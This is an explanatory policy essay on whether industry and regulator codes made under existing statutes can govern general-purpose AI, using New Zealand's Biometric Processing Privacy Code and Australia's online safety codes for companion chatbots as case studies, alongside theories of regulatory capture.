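# Can sector codes under existing statutes govern capable AI systems?

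## What a sector code is and how to judge one

A sector code is a set of detailed rules for one industry, activity or kind of data, which a regulator makes or approves under an existing statute. Examples include privacy codes for health records and safety codes for social media. Many governments oversee artificial intelligence mostly through rules like these and the guidance that bank supervisors and medical device regulators already issue, and have not passed a general AI law. The most capable systems are difficult to oversee this way because they do not belong to one sector. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into products for banking, medicine, schooling or any other field.

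In *Making the most of the AI opportunity* (2024), the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent research and advisory body, argues for starting with existing law. Its reasoning is that people could already do most AI-related harms without AI, and that laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and negligence already cover them. For example, the debate over the EU's AI Act raised the case of a system that plays inaudible sounds to keep truck drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe. Australia already caps drivers' hours, so the practice is illegal there even though no rule mentions AI. The Commission therefore recommends that governments check existing rules, amend them where they fall short, and write new ones only where the benefits exceed the costs.

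Brennan, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Productivity, and Australia's Choice of Regulatory Framework*, favour much the same approach but say it works only if regulators interpret the old laws consistently and have the resources to apply them. The truck example has a second limit, which is that a cap on driving hours does not cover the company that built the sound system.

### How a statute hands over rule-making

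Legislatures are slow to write laws and seldom revise them, so they often put a general duty into a statute and give a regulator or minister the power to fill in the detail. Any rule, code, standard or guidance made under such a power is a secondary instrument. The statute fixes who may make the instrument, on what subjects, by what procedure, and the consequences of departing from it. A binding rule that exceeds those limits can be challenged in court. The chain of authority is usually easy to trace. For example, the Federal Register of Legislation, Australia's official database of laws, lists beside each instrument the section that authorises it. These limits are also why a regulator cannot simply turn a privacy code into a general AI code. A power to make rules about personal information does not cover, say, a model's usefulness for designing weapons.

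In New Zealand, the regulator writes privacy codes, and they are binding. The *Privacy Act 2020* lets the Privacy Commissioner issue a code that tightens, loosens or spells out the Act's general privacy principles for a class of information, organisation, activity or industry. An organisation that follows the code has a defence even if its conduct would otherwise breach a principle, and one that departs from the code is treated as breaching a principle even if its conduct would otherwise have been lawful. The Commissioner can therefore use a code to change the law as well as explain it, but no code may cut back people's rights to see and correct information about themselves. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's page *Codes of practice* describes the codes as "part of the law". A breach leads to the Act's complaints process, and most of the principles don't give people a right they can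 enforce directly in court.

Australia uses co-regulation for online safety, in which industry drafts the rules and a regulator approves and enforces them. Under the 2021 text of the Online Safety Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021), the eSafety Commissioner asks a body representing one section of the online industry to write a code. That body must publish its draft and consider comments from the public and from companies in the section. The Commissioner may then register the code if it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. If industry produces no code or an inadequate one, the Commissioner may write an industry standard instead.

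A company that breaches a standard is liable to a penalty straight away, whereas one that breaches a registered code risks a formal warning or a direction to comply, and faces a penalty only if it ignores the direction. Parliament can strike down a standard, but eSafety (the Commissioner's office) explains that codes drafted by industry do not go before Parliament for scrutiny.

The UK's *Data Protection Act 2018* provides for a weaker form of code. The Information Commissioner writes codes on set subjects, including the design of online services that children are likely to use, and either House of Parliament can block one. Ignoring a code does not by itself expose a company to legal proceedings, and any violation would be of the statute. But a court or tribunal must take any relevant provision of the code into account when it decides a question before it, and so must the Commissioner when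 enforcing data protection law. In practice, a company that departs from a code would want a good explanation of how its approach still complies with the law.

Plain guidance carries the least legal weight. A regulator publishes what it thinks the statute requires, or what it would like to see, and nobody breaks the law merely by doing something else. Guidance can still change behaviour where a regulator examines the same firms year after year, as bank supervisors do. Some instruments fall between guidance and binding rules. Australia's Basic Online Safety Expectations set out what the government expects of online services. According to the *Online Safety Act Fact sheet*, providers face civil penalties for failing to report on their compliance. The sanction for not meeting the Expectations themselves is that the Commissioner can name the provider publicly.

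### Capture, and the case for letting industry help

Letting companies draft their own rules raises the suspicion that the rules will serve the companies. The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this suspicion in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), arguing that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry can use the state's power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and fix prices. Firms often prefer barriers to entry over subsidies, because subsidies would attract newcomers who would share them. Firms usually win because each has a great deal at stake, while each voter has little reason to learn about the issue.

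Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the road. Limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and where trucks competed less with trains because the average rail haul was longer. The three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

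That looks like railways and farmers getting the limits they wanted. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, give another explanation, from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. States with long rail hauls may be thinly populated, so heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, and a legislature concerned only with the public might have set the same limits. Carrigan and Coglianese also point out that later events counted against Stigler's "as a rule". Within a few years of his article, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, and industry had been fighting a wave of new consumer and environmental regulation that it plainly had not sought.

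So a pattern that fits capture does not establish it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think the mistake of treating such patterns as proof runs through the whole literature. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to come round to the railroads' view. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the commission was captured, but it contains only a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter.

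Their own definition is stricter. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter describes capture as regulation "consistently directed away from the public interest" so that it favours the firms it is supposed to control. A single favour is not enough, and neither is a rule that happens to suit both industry and the public. The longer version that The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes from the book includes regulation "in law or application", so a strict code that a regulator quietly declines to enforce can count. "Public interest" is hard to define, and Carpenter suggests using the statute's purpose, so that capture happens when special interests have moved policy away from what the legislature set out to achieve. This test suits sector codes because each is made under a statute whose purposes anyone can look up.

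In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite also worry about capture, but they start from the opposite problem, that the state cannot inspect everything. Their example is American securities dealers. In 1968 the dealers' own association inspected 45 per cent of its members; the following year government inspectors reached 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside it. Company inspectors also tend to know the business better and know where to look. But Ayres and Braithwaite concede that firms more able to regulate themselves are not necessarily more willing to.

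For firms unwilling to comply, they propose an enforcement pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up to warnings and penalties if persuasion fails, and comes back down when the firm improves. They argue that the tougher the sanction at the top, the less often the regulator will need it. The Australian scheme has roughly this shape, with industry drafting at the base, followed by warnings, directions, penalties and the threat of a standard written by the Commissioner.

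The 1992 book proposes including citizens' groups as a third party, because an industry can capture a regulator that cooperates closely with it. In its proposal for nursing homes, a residents' council could bring enforcement action on the same footing as the government inspector, which is much more than a chance to comment on a draft. Braithwaite later argued in *Responsive regulation* that without some third party, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this prediction still needs evidence in each case, and the 1992 book itself allowed that the three-sided arrangement might fail in practice.

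One of the book's arguments, about how quickly rules can adapt, bears directly on AI. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that general rules adapt slowly because every industry they affect wants its objections heard, and an exception for one firm becomes a precedent for the next. Rules that a single firm writes for itself, with public approval and public enforcement, can change as fast as the firm does. They make this claim only for firm-by-firm rules, which they call enforced self-regulation and distinguish from co-regulation. The members of a whole section of industry still have to agree on a code, so a sector code is unlikely to gain much of this advantage.

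### Four tests

Clarke (2026) uses a longer checklist for judging a regulatory regime, scoring the EU's law on sixteen criteria in *An Evaluation of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act against a Normative Framework*. He acknowledges that the weights and scores depend on subjective judgement. The four tests of responsiveness, capture, enforcement and coverage are coarser, but most of the evidence for them is on the public record.

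**Responsiveness** is the number of months from the first formal step (a request for a code, a consultation draft, or the start of a statutory duty to write one) to the day the instrument has legal force, and then the time it takes to amend it when the technology changes. Registers and official notices supply the dates. The statutes put a floor under the answer:

| Instrument | Time built into the procedure | How it changes |
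|---|---|---|
| New Zealand privacy code | Public notice and submissions, then 28 days from publication | Same procedure; an urgent change can skip consultation but lasts a year at most |
| Australian industry code | At least 120 days for industry to answer a request, including at least 30 days of consultation | Only by replacing the code; a minor change can skip consultation |
| Australian industry standard | At least 30 days of consultation | Same consultation, except for minor changes |
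| UK data protection code | 40 days before Parliament, not counting long breaks, then 21 days | Amendments go before Parliament in the same way |

In practice, the process takes longer, because most of the work happens before these clocks start. How long a code takes to amend matters as much as how long it takes to make. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Key online safety measures and status* (2025), the Basic Online Safety Expectations date from 2022, and the government amended them in May 2024 to deal with generative AI. That was about eighteen months after ChatGPT appeared. However, a fast procedure usually omits the step where outsiders can object.

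The **capture** test covers who drafted the instrument, who lobbied over it, and what changed as a result. In Australia, eSafety reports that industry associations representing companies such as Google, Microsoft and Yahoo steered the drafting of the second round of codes. Parliament intended industry to draft the codes, so industry authorship alone doesn't prove capture. Better evidence comes from comparing the first draft, the submissions and the final text to see whose requests were adopted and whether those changes served the statute's purposes or worked against them.

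The web engineer Mark Nottingham objected that Australia's proposed codes "heavily favour big Internet platform providers" at the expense of small businesses, community groups and individuals. Stigler would predict such a barrier to entry, but the complaint alone doesn't establish capture. We would also need to know whether the big providers asked for the provisions that produce this effect, and whether a safety reason explains those provisions equally well. Refusals by the regulator are evidence against capture. The Commissioner initially accepted five of the first eight drafts, according to the Australian Government.

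**Enforcement** covers the regulator's powers, the maximum penalties and the actions it has taken. An enforcement gap is the difference between what a rule requires and what the regulator has the powers, staff and will to secure. Maximum penalties can mislead because they don't show what any company has paid. The Australian Act began with a civil penalty of 500 penalty units (a unit is a sum of money that the government updates from time to time), and eSafety now puts the top fine at A$49.5 million. Published warnings, directions, investigations and court cases are better evidence. If there are none, companies may all be complying or the regulator may not be checking. Under the pyramid theory, a heavy penalty that the regulator never uses might even be a success, so activity lower down the pyramid is more useful evidence.

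**Coverage** is the range of actors, systems and harms that an instrument legally reaches, and it can be judged from the instrument's definitions. For AI the main distinction is between the developer, who builds a model, and the deployer, who uses it in its own work or product, because they control different things. In the three kinds of supply chain the Productivity Commission describes, a company builds a system in-house, sends requests over an interface to a model that somebody else runs, or has a model built or adjusted for it. When a system is built in-house, the developer and deployer are the same company. When a model is used over an interface, the developer can watch for misuse and can alter or withdraw the model, while the deployer chooses the task, the data that goes in and the people who act on what comes out. The Commission compares AI with cars, where manufacturers are responsible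 for the vehicle and drivers for the driving, and expects AI rules to divide responsibility in the same way.

In a third situation, a developer may use a model internally, with no outside deployer, before release or without ever releasing it. Many sector codes start from a service or a customer. For instance, most of the activities that an Australian online safety code can cover are services "provided to end-users in Australia".

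### One model, four uses

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it through an interface. A bank uses it to help assess loan applications. A clinic uses it to write up consultations and suggest diagnoses. A small firm builds it into a homework app for children. For some months before release, the developer's own engineers used it to write software and run experiments.

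A banking supervisor oversees the bank's soundness and risk management, including how the bank checks the models it relies on and chooses its suppliers. The developer is one of those suppliers, so the supervisor usually reaches it indirectly, by requiring the bank to obtain test results or contract terms, or to stop using the product. Some countries have also given financial regulators direct powers over important suppliers. A privacy regulator has separate authority over what the bank does with applicants' personal information.

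When a clinic uses AI software, who is regulated depends on what the software is for. The privacy regulator has authority over the clinic because it holds health information. Community Law's *Special privacy rules for specific areas and issues* explains that New Zealand's Health Information Privacy Code binds health agencies. The medical device regulator has authority over whoever supplies the software for a medical purpose. That could be a firm that builds the model into a diagnostic product, or the developer itself if it markets the model for diagnosis. If the clinic's doctors open a general chatbot and ask it about a patient, the device regulator may have authority over no one, and responsibility then falls mostly on the doctors and the bodies that license them.

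An online safety regulator and a data protection regulator both have authority over the company that provides the homework app. In the UK, the code on children's services would apply to the app if it handles personal data and children are likely to use it. The same regulators have authority over the developer only if it also offers a chatbot directly to the public and children use it, and then only in its role as a service provider.

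One update to the model would change all three products. The banking supervisor could order the bank to test the new version, and the online safety regulator could take action against the app, but neither could act in the other's field or in the clinic. A privacy regulator could examine all three, but only their handling of personal information.

Before release there was no borrower, patient or child, and so no obvious sector. The developer still had to obey the laws that apply to any company, including those on employment, computer crime and negligence, and a privacy regulator had authority if the model or its training involved personal information. But no regulator enforcing these laws has a general remit over how capable a model is or what it can do inside the company's own systems. Even the EU's AI Act, which was written for AI, defines general-purpose models, in a passage Clarke quotes,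 to exclude those used "before release on the market for research, development and prototyping activities". That exclusion easily covers engineers using an unreleased model for experiments, but it is less clear that it covers a company giving an unreleased model much of its everyday work.

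## New Zealand's privacy code for biometric systems

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025*, New Zealand's seventh privacy code, applies to almost any organisation whose software uses people's faces, voices, fingerprints or movements to recognise them or work out things about them. Supermarkets, banks and government departments all follow the same rules, so the code is a good test of how far an existing statute can govern AI used across sectors.

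The Commissioner made the code under section 32 of the Privacy Act, treating biometric information as a class of information and biometric processing as a class of activity. According to the text on the government's official New Zealand Legislation site, an industry body can apply for a code, but the Commissioner can also start work without a request, as happened here. A minister must present each new code to the House of Representatives, which may disallow it.

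When an organisation processes biometrics automatically, the code's rules replace the Act's general privacy principles. Many of the rules repeat the matching principle unchanged, but the main differences are in collection, notice and use. The rest of the Act, including the complaints process, still applies. If a person does the checking, as when shop staff look at a driver licence, only the general principles apply.

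### The main rules

Biometric processing takes three forms. Verification compares a person with their own stored record, as a passport gate does. Identification compares a person with a whole database to find out who they are. Categorisation infers something about a person, such as their age, ethnicity, mood, tiredness or health. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code* (2024), a consultation paper on the second draft, notes that biometric rules in other countries had not typically covered categorisation. Categorisation is also closest to what a general-purpose model does when a user asks it about a person in a photograph.

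Rule 1 sets the conditions for collecting biometric information. The organisation needs a lawful purpose, and the processing must be necessary for it. "Necessary" means that the processing works and that no alternative with less privacy risk would work as well. The organisation must also have reasonable safeguards and believe, on reasonable grounds, that the processing is proportionate to its likely impact on people.

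Under the proportionality test, a private benefit to the organisation must outweigh the privacy risk "to a substantial degree", while a public benefit, or a clear benefit to the people being scanned, only has to outweigh it. The organisation must also take account of cultural effects on Māori. "Privacy risk" is defined broadly to include misidentification, error rates that differ by race or sex, and surveillance that deters people from exercising their rights, so the test covers some harms that have little to do with data leaks.

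An organisation that cannot yet show that its biometric processing is necessary may run a trial for up to six months and extend it once by up to six more. It does not have to meet the necessity test until the trial ends, but the other rules apply throughout.

Rule 3 requires an organisation to take reasonable steps, before or at the moment of collection, to tell people clearly and conspicuously that it is collecting biometric information, for what specific purpose, and whether they have an alternative. It must also explain how long it keeps the information and how to complain. It doesn't have to publish its proportionality assessment, but if it does, it must tell people where to find it.

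Rule 10 contains the strictest limits. Even with a person's consent, an organisation may not use biometrics to infer their emotions, personality, intentions or mental state, except to help with accessibility, to prevent or lessen a serious threat to health or safety, or for research with ethical approval. The same limit applies to sorting people by race, sex or sexual orientation, but not by age. An organisation may infer health information if the person expressly authorises it. It may track tiredness or attention only to reduce a risk to health or safety, so a trucking company can check whether drivers are nodding off, but an employer cannot monitor office staff just to see whether they are concentrating.

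### Four years to make, six months to amend

Work on the code began with a position paper in October 2021, according to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner consulted the public in 2022 on whether New Zealand needed special rules, tested proposals with selected groups in 2023, and published drafts in April and December 2024. It issued the code on 21 July 2025. The code came into force for new systems on 3 November 2025. Organisations already using biometrics have a grace period that ends on 3 August 2026, according to the Office.

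The code took about 19 months from the first consultation draft in April 2024 to gain legal force, and almost 28 to apply to everyone. Counting from the position paper gives 49 and 58 months, but that paper only explained how the existing Act applied to biometrics, so the draft is the fairer starting point for comparison with other instruments. The Act's 28-day minimum between publication and legal force had little effect on any of these figures.

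The first amendment was much quicker. The Privacy Amendment Act 2025, parts of which took effect that September, added a principle about personal information that an organisation obtains from someone other than the person concerned. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025 Amendment No 1* (2026), made on 25 March 2026, added a matching rule 3A to the code from 1 May. Systems already running when the code began had until 3 August to comply. An organisation that gets face or voice data from a third party must now take reasonable steps to tell the people concerned, including why it has the information and how to complain. It need not do so if the company that first collected the information has already told them all this.

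Parliament had already decided the substance of the amendment, so the amendment is weak evidence of how fast the Commissioner could respond to a new technology. The Commissioner can amend the code at any time, but the code only requires a review to start by 3 November 2028.

### The supermarket trial

While the Office was drafting the code, the Commissioner recommended that Foodstuffs North Island, a supermarket company, run a trial of facial recognition in its stores. The Commissioner monitored the trial and opened an inquiry into it. From 8 February to 7 September 2024, cameras in 25 supermarkets scanned the face of everyone who came in, and software compared each face with a watchlist of people of interest to the store.

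The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* counts 225,972,004 scans, including repeat scans of the same person. The system deleted 99.999% of them within a minute. It raised 1,742 alerts, about one for every 130,000 scans. Of these, 1,208 were confirmed matches and about three in ten were not. A news report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New Zealand privacy inquiry into supermarket use of facial recognition technology* adds that staff approached the wrong person nine times and asked two of those shoppers to leave. That is about one wrong approach for every 190 alerts, a more useful comparison than the total number of scans because most scans never led to anything.

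The Commissioner announced the findings on 4 June 2025. The trial had complied with the Privacy Act because its safeguards reduced a high level of intrusion to an acceptable one. Warner reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that the inquiry also found the technology reduced harmful behaviour, but that this was "not a green light" for other retailers. Foodstuffs would need to make further improvements before using the system permanently or in more stores.

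Biometric Update's *New Zealand's privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* reports that the Commissioner still had questions about bias and about effects on Māori and Pacific people. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, a guest post for a civil liberties group, Mary Sagen argues that the inquiry's report contains serious accuracy problems.

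The trial took place under close supervision, and the regulator who judged it had also suggested it. Other stores may not do as well without that supervision. The company's South Island counterpart has already published a proportionality assessment for its own trial, and according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*, the assessment relies on the North Island trial as evidence that facial recognition works in a comparable setting. Rule 1 makes necessity depend on "the particular circumstances", so the Commissioner may have to decide how much one chain's results can prove for another.

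### What changed between the drafts

In 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner proposed requiring organisations to get people's informed consent before collecting their biometrics. The Law Association of New Zealand notes that this would have brought the country into line with Australia and the EU. The Office dropped the proposal before it published a draft code. Its *Exposure draft of a biometric processing code of practice* (2024), published alongside the April draft, gives two reasons. A general consent rule would have been impractical where cameras work at a distance or an employer has power over the person, and it would have needed so many exceptions that it lost its value. Consent also puts the burden on busy people who may not think about what they are agreeing to. The Office preferred to make organisations justify collecting biometrics.

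The April draft still listed consent, as the first of eight example safeguards. In December the Office moved the whole list into guidance, arguing that the right safeguards depend on the context and that organisations might treat a list as a checklist. It said the legal effect was the same, since organisations still had to adopt relevant safeguards. *New Zealand's proposed biometrics code continues to raise consent concerns* (Sinha, 2025) reports that Consumer NZ, the country's leading consumer group, objected to losing the consent safeguard. Biometric Update's *Consumer and legal groups say New Zealand's biometrics code still has deficiencies* describes similar complaints from legal groups. The Office's argument is correct but incomplete, because a court or complainant can point to a safeguard in the code more easily than to one in guidance.

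Several other provisions changed as well:

| Subject | April 2024 draft | December 2024 draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent as a safeguard | First of eight listed examples | In guidance only | In guidance only |
| Web scraping of faces and voices | Specific restriction | No specific limit | No specific limit |
| Inferring emotion | Limit with narrow exceptions | Limit with narrow exceptions | Limit with narrow exceptions |
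| Tracking attention or tiredness | Limit with a safety exception | No specific limit | Limit with a safety exception |
| Delay of the necessity test during a trial | No provision | Effectiveness only | The whole test |
| Grace period for existing users | 6 months | 9 months | 9 months, after a later start |

The removal of the restriction on web scraping (copying material from websites in bulk) is the change that looks most like regulatory capture. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Report back on consultation* (2024), which summarises 250 submissions on the April draft, records broad support for the restriction. The Office removed it anyway, citing feedback and the tension between freely available information and people's expectations of privacy. In the next round, submitters from the privacy sector welcomed the removal because the restriction might have hindered the collection of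 biometric information to train and improve biometric systems. The change therefore helps companies that build such systems, against the wishes of most submitters who had commented on the restriction. Rule 4 still provides a weaker protection by prohibiting unfair or unreasonably intrusive collection.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner also gave organisations a later start, a longer transition and a wider trial exemption. Its *Summary of submissions* (2025), which covers 146 submissions on the December draft, shows that the organisations the code would regulate had asked for the extra time. The Office kept the limit on emotion recognition, although more submitters opposed it than supported it. Businesses, industry bodies and some government agencies wanted to analyse callers' voices, monitor crowds or spot problem gamblers, and some suggested an exception for consent, which the Office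 did not add. It also restored the limit on attention tracking after critics warned about intrusive monitoring of workers.

Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation consistently directed away from the public interest, and these decisions went in both directions. Pressure for looser rules also came from outside industry. Biometric Update's *New Zealand Privacy Commissioner seeks feedback for Privacy Amendment Bill* reported that the government was reviewing privacy law, partly to find legal barriers to facial recognition in shops.

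### Enforcement without fines

The Commissioner cannot fine an organisation for breaking the code. The Legislation Advisory Committee's *Privacy and dealing with information about people* explains that the usual route is a complaint to the Commissioner, followed if necessary by a claim before the Human Rights Review Tribunal. The Commissioner can also issue a compliance notice ordering an organisation to fix a breach. Future of Privacy Forum's *A deep dive into New Zealand's new privacy law* lists these notices and a new penalties framework among the 2020 Act's main changes.

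This system relies on people noticing that something has gone wrong. Shoppers who have seen a sign can complain about being scanned, but they can't easily tell whether the store weighed the risks properly, because the store makes that assessment itself and can keep it private. Advocacy groups and some government bodies raised this concern about rule 1, and some asked for compulsory publication of the assessments. The Office replied that requiring publication was probably outside the Commissioner's code-making powers. The statute, not industry, seems to have prevented a stronger rule.

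*When it comes to privacy, New Zealand needs to lift its game* (2026), a statement by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner dated 25 November, describes compliance with the Privacy Act as "too low" and calls for a stronger Act. In a survey the Office ran that year, 73% of New Zealanders supported large court-ordered fines for serious breaches and 70% supported a power to audit organisations. The statement mentions biometrics as a technology that organisations can introduce safely, but does not mention any action under the code. By then the code had applied to everyone for less than four months, a short time for a complaint to be made and decided.

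### A general-purpose model that reads faces and voices

The code's definitions depend on what software does with a face or voice, regardless of its design or other capabilities. The code therefore covers a general-purpose model whenever an organisation uses it for one of the three kinds of biometric processing.

Suppose a bank connects such a model to its call centre. If the model checks a caller's voice against a stored voiceprint, that is verification, and the bank must first satisfy rule 1. If it infers from the caller's tone that they are anxious or lying, rule 10 prohibits this unless one of the narrow exceptions applies. If it only registers that the caller is shouting, the code doesn't apply, because anyone could hear that. If it transcribes the call and infers anxiety from the words, the code probably doesn't apply either, because the December 2024 consultation paper put analysis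 of the words people use outside its scope. That leaves such inferences to the Act's general principles. A model that handles text and sound together could infer anxiety from either the words or the tone, and the bank may find it hard to know which one the model used.

The rules also cover a change of use. If the bank wants to run the model over years of recorded calls to identify voices, rule 10 requires it to show first that this is necessary and proportionate and that it has safeguards. This matters with general-purpose models because a supplier's update can give an existing customer a new ability without any new equipment.

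Most of these duties fall on the bank. Rule 5 makes it responsible for preventing misuse when it passes biometric information to a service provider, and rule 12 generally requires comparable protection when it discloses the information overseas. The bank may therefore make demands of the developer in a contract. The developer has its own duties if it collects biometric information for its own biometric processing, for example to train a voice recognition product. The code can also apply to a foreign company for business it carries on in New Zealand. Since the May 2026 amendment, a company that gathers faces from the public web to build a recognition system must also take reasonable steps to notify people. Rule 3A has exceptions for research and for protecting trade secrets, but not for publicly available information.

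The code defines biometric information as information used for biometric processing. A developer that trains a general model on millions of photographs, without aiming to recognise or categorise the people in them, is therefore probably outside the code at that stage, even if the finished model can do both well.

The code also does not cover some uses of the finished model. It does not apply to health agencies handling patients' health information, which falls under a separate privacy code. It also excludes analysis built into a consumer product solely to give people their own information or an entertaining or immersive experience. A company selling an AI companion that reads its user's mood might try to rely on that exclusion. Private individuals are mostly exempt. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Commissioner sets expectations about smart glasses* (2026) explains that someone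 who films strangers through AI glasses for personal purposes will generally not breach the Act unless the conduct is "highly offensive". The Commissioner said facial recognition in such glasses would add to his concerns.

The code does not cover other harmful things the same model might do, such as helping someone write malicious software, giving a customer wrong financial advice in text, or breaking into a computer system while carrying out a task. It also does not require developers to test a model for such abilities before release, and section 32 would not allow a code to require this.

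## Australia's online safety codes and AI chatbots

Australia's online safety codes control what online services show and send to people, especially children, whereas New Zealand's biometric code controls how organisations use software to read people. Since 9 March 2026 the Australian codes have applied to companion chatbots, AI programs that play the part of a user's friend or romantic partner. Technology trade associations drafted the codes, so the codes' history shows what rules an industry proposes for itself and how far a regulator can push it. The codes may not last long, because on 25 November 2026 Parliament passed a law that the government intends as their replacement.

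The Online Safety Act 2021 divides the online industry into eight sections, such as social media, search engines and app stores. An association representing each section drafts its code. The eSafety Commissioner registers the code if she finds its safeguards appropriate, and otherwise writes a binding standard in its place.

Two of the eight sections matter most for AI. "Relevant electronic services" let users communicate with one another, and include email, messaging, dating services and online games. "Designated internet services" are roughly the apps and websites that fit no other section. According to eSafety's *Overview of the Phase 2 Industry Codes* (2025), they include some services that deploy or distribute generative AI models.

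### The first phase

eSafety (the Commissioner's office) split the work in two. The first phase dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and support for terrorism, and the second with material that is legal for adults but not for children.

The first phase began with a position paper in September 2021. In 2023 the Commissioner sent back the draft code for search engines because search companies had begun adding generative AI to their products, and she later registered a revised version. She did not accept the drafts for relevant electronic services and designated internet services, and wrote standards for both instead. The phase produced six codes and two standards, according to eSafety's *Online Safety Codes and Standards*.

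The search engine draft went out of date before it had legal force. The Commissioner's power to refuse it was useful because a registered code can be changed in substance only by replacing it. If she had registered the draft a few months earlier, industry would have had to write a replacement code to cover AI.

The instruments took effect between December 2023 and December 2024, 27 to 39 months after the position paper. This slightly overstates the time taken, since the formal requests to industry came after the paper. The two standards took effect last, about a year after the first codes, so a refusal meant a long delay. They cover the sections where most chatbots belong, and ChatGPT had been public for two years by the time they took effect.

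### The second phase

In July 2024 eSafety sent notices to five associations. Four represent telecoms companies, electronics suppliers and game makers, and the fifth, the Digital Industry Group (DIGI), represents companies such as Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok. eSafety asked for codes that would keep children away from age-restricted material and give all users tools to limit what they see. Age-restricted material is mostly material that Australia's classification scheme would rate R18+ or X18+. eSafety encouraged the drafters to concentrate on pornography, high-impact violence, and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.

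| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | eSafety sends notices to the associations |
| 22 October to 22 November 2024 | Associations consult the public on drafts |
| 19 December 2024 | Original deadline |
| 28 February and 27 March 2025 | Associations submit drafts |
| 20 April 2025 | Commissioner's preliminary view is that the drafts are inadequate |
| 20 May 2025 | Final date for revised drafts |
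| 27 June 2025 | Commissioner registers three codes, including search engines |
| 9 September 2025 | Commissioner registers the other six |
| 27 December 2025 and 9 March 2026 | The two groups of codes come into force |

According to eSafety, at industry's request the Commissioner granted the associations several extensions to the original deadline so that they could take account of new rules in Australia and abroad. These included the minimum age for social media accounts, which Parliament passed while the associations were drafting. After the associations submitted their drafts, the Commissioner told them that none met the Act's test.

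Companion chatbots were one of the main points in dispute. In June 2025 the Commissioner objected that the protections for companion features did not cover the same features inside messaging services and social networks that include chatbots, as X does with Grok. School nurses had told her office that children as young as ten were spending up to five hours a day with chatbots, sometimes in sexual conversations. She acknowledged that these reports were anecdotal. She warned that she would write standards if the remaining drafts still fell short. Industry agreed to make some changes, and she registered all six drafts in September.

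The codes on chatbots took 20 months from the notices to legal force, about the same as the 19 months New Zealand needed from its first draft. The Act requires only 120 days between a request and a draft. Extensions and redrafting took five months, from the original deadline to the final date for revised drafts, and companies had six months after registration to prepare. App stores did not have to check ages until 9 September 2026, 26 months after the notices.

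### What the codes require of AI services

According to eSafety's *Age-Restricted Material Codes*, a chatbot or other generative AI service that could produce age-restricted material must either have safeguards that prevent such material or check that its users are adults. eSafety describes the same choice for companion chatbots, which must also offer crisis and mental health information. The codes do not prescribe a method of checking ages, and providers need not ask for government ID.

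For the maker of a general-purpose assistant, blocking the material for everyone is usually cheaper than checking ages. The company needs age checks as well only if users can easily get the model to write explicit scenes despite its safeguards. Whether it must check ages therefore depends on how well the safeguards work, which only testing can show and which may change whenever the developer updates the model.

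The first phase still applies alongside the second. Which instrument governs an AI service depends on both the kind of service and the kind of material:

| AI service | Child sexual abuse and terrorist material | Pornography, high-impact violence and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone chatbot or companion app | Standard | Code |
| Site that distributes AI models | Standard | Code |
| Companion feature in a messaging app or online game | Standard | Code |
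| Chatbot inside a social network | Code | Code |
| AI-generated answers in a search engine | Code | Code |

Only a breach of a standard exposes a company to an immediate penalty. A company whose companion app generates child abuse material can therefore be penalised at once. If the app instead holds sexual conversations with a twelve-year-old that don't themselves amount to abuse material, the Commissioner would normally have to direct the company to comply before it faces a penalty.

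Australia's scheme covers sites that distribute models as well as the companies that deploy them. This is unusual for a sector code, but important, because someone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards and run it on a home computer, where no service provider can see what it generates. The company running the download site is often the last one in the supply chain that a regulator can influence.

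The codes remain tied to types of content, however. A companion chatbot probably breaches none of them if it encourages a lonely teenager to give up on human friends but never produces anything sexual, violent or related to self-harm.

### Questions, warnings and penalties

An AI provider that breaches a direction to comply with a code faces a maximum penalty of A$49.5 million, according to eSafety. Some accounts give A$9.9 million, which is the maximum before Australian law multiplies it by five for companies.

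In October 2025, before the codes on chatbots took effect, eSafety used a milder power. It sent transparency notices, which are formal demands for information, to four companion services: Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI. Soon after the codes took effect, eSafety published what it had learned. None of the four had meaningful age checks, and they relied mainly on users to state their own age when signing up. Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated trust and safety or moderation staff. Chai, Chub AI and Nomi did not direct users to crisis support when they detected signs of self-harm in a chat.

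The findings on illegal material were worse. Nomi and Chub AI did not monitor the inputs and outputs of every AI model they used, and had not tested every model for ways to misuse it. Chai and Nomi did not warn users that prompting for child sexual abuse material could be a crime, and did not report such material to the authorities.

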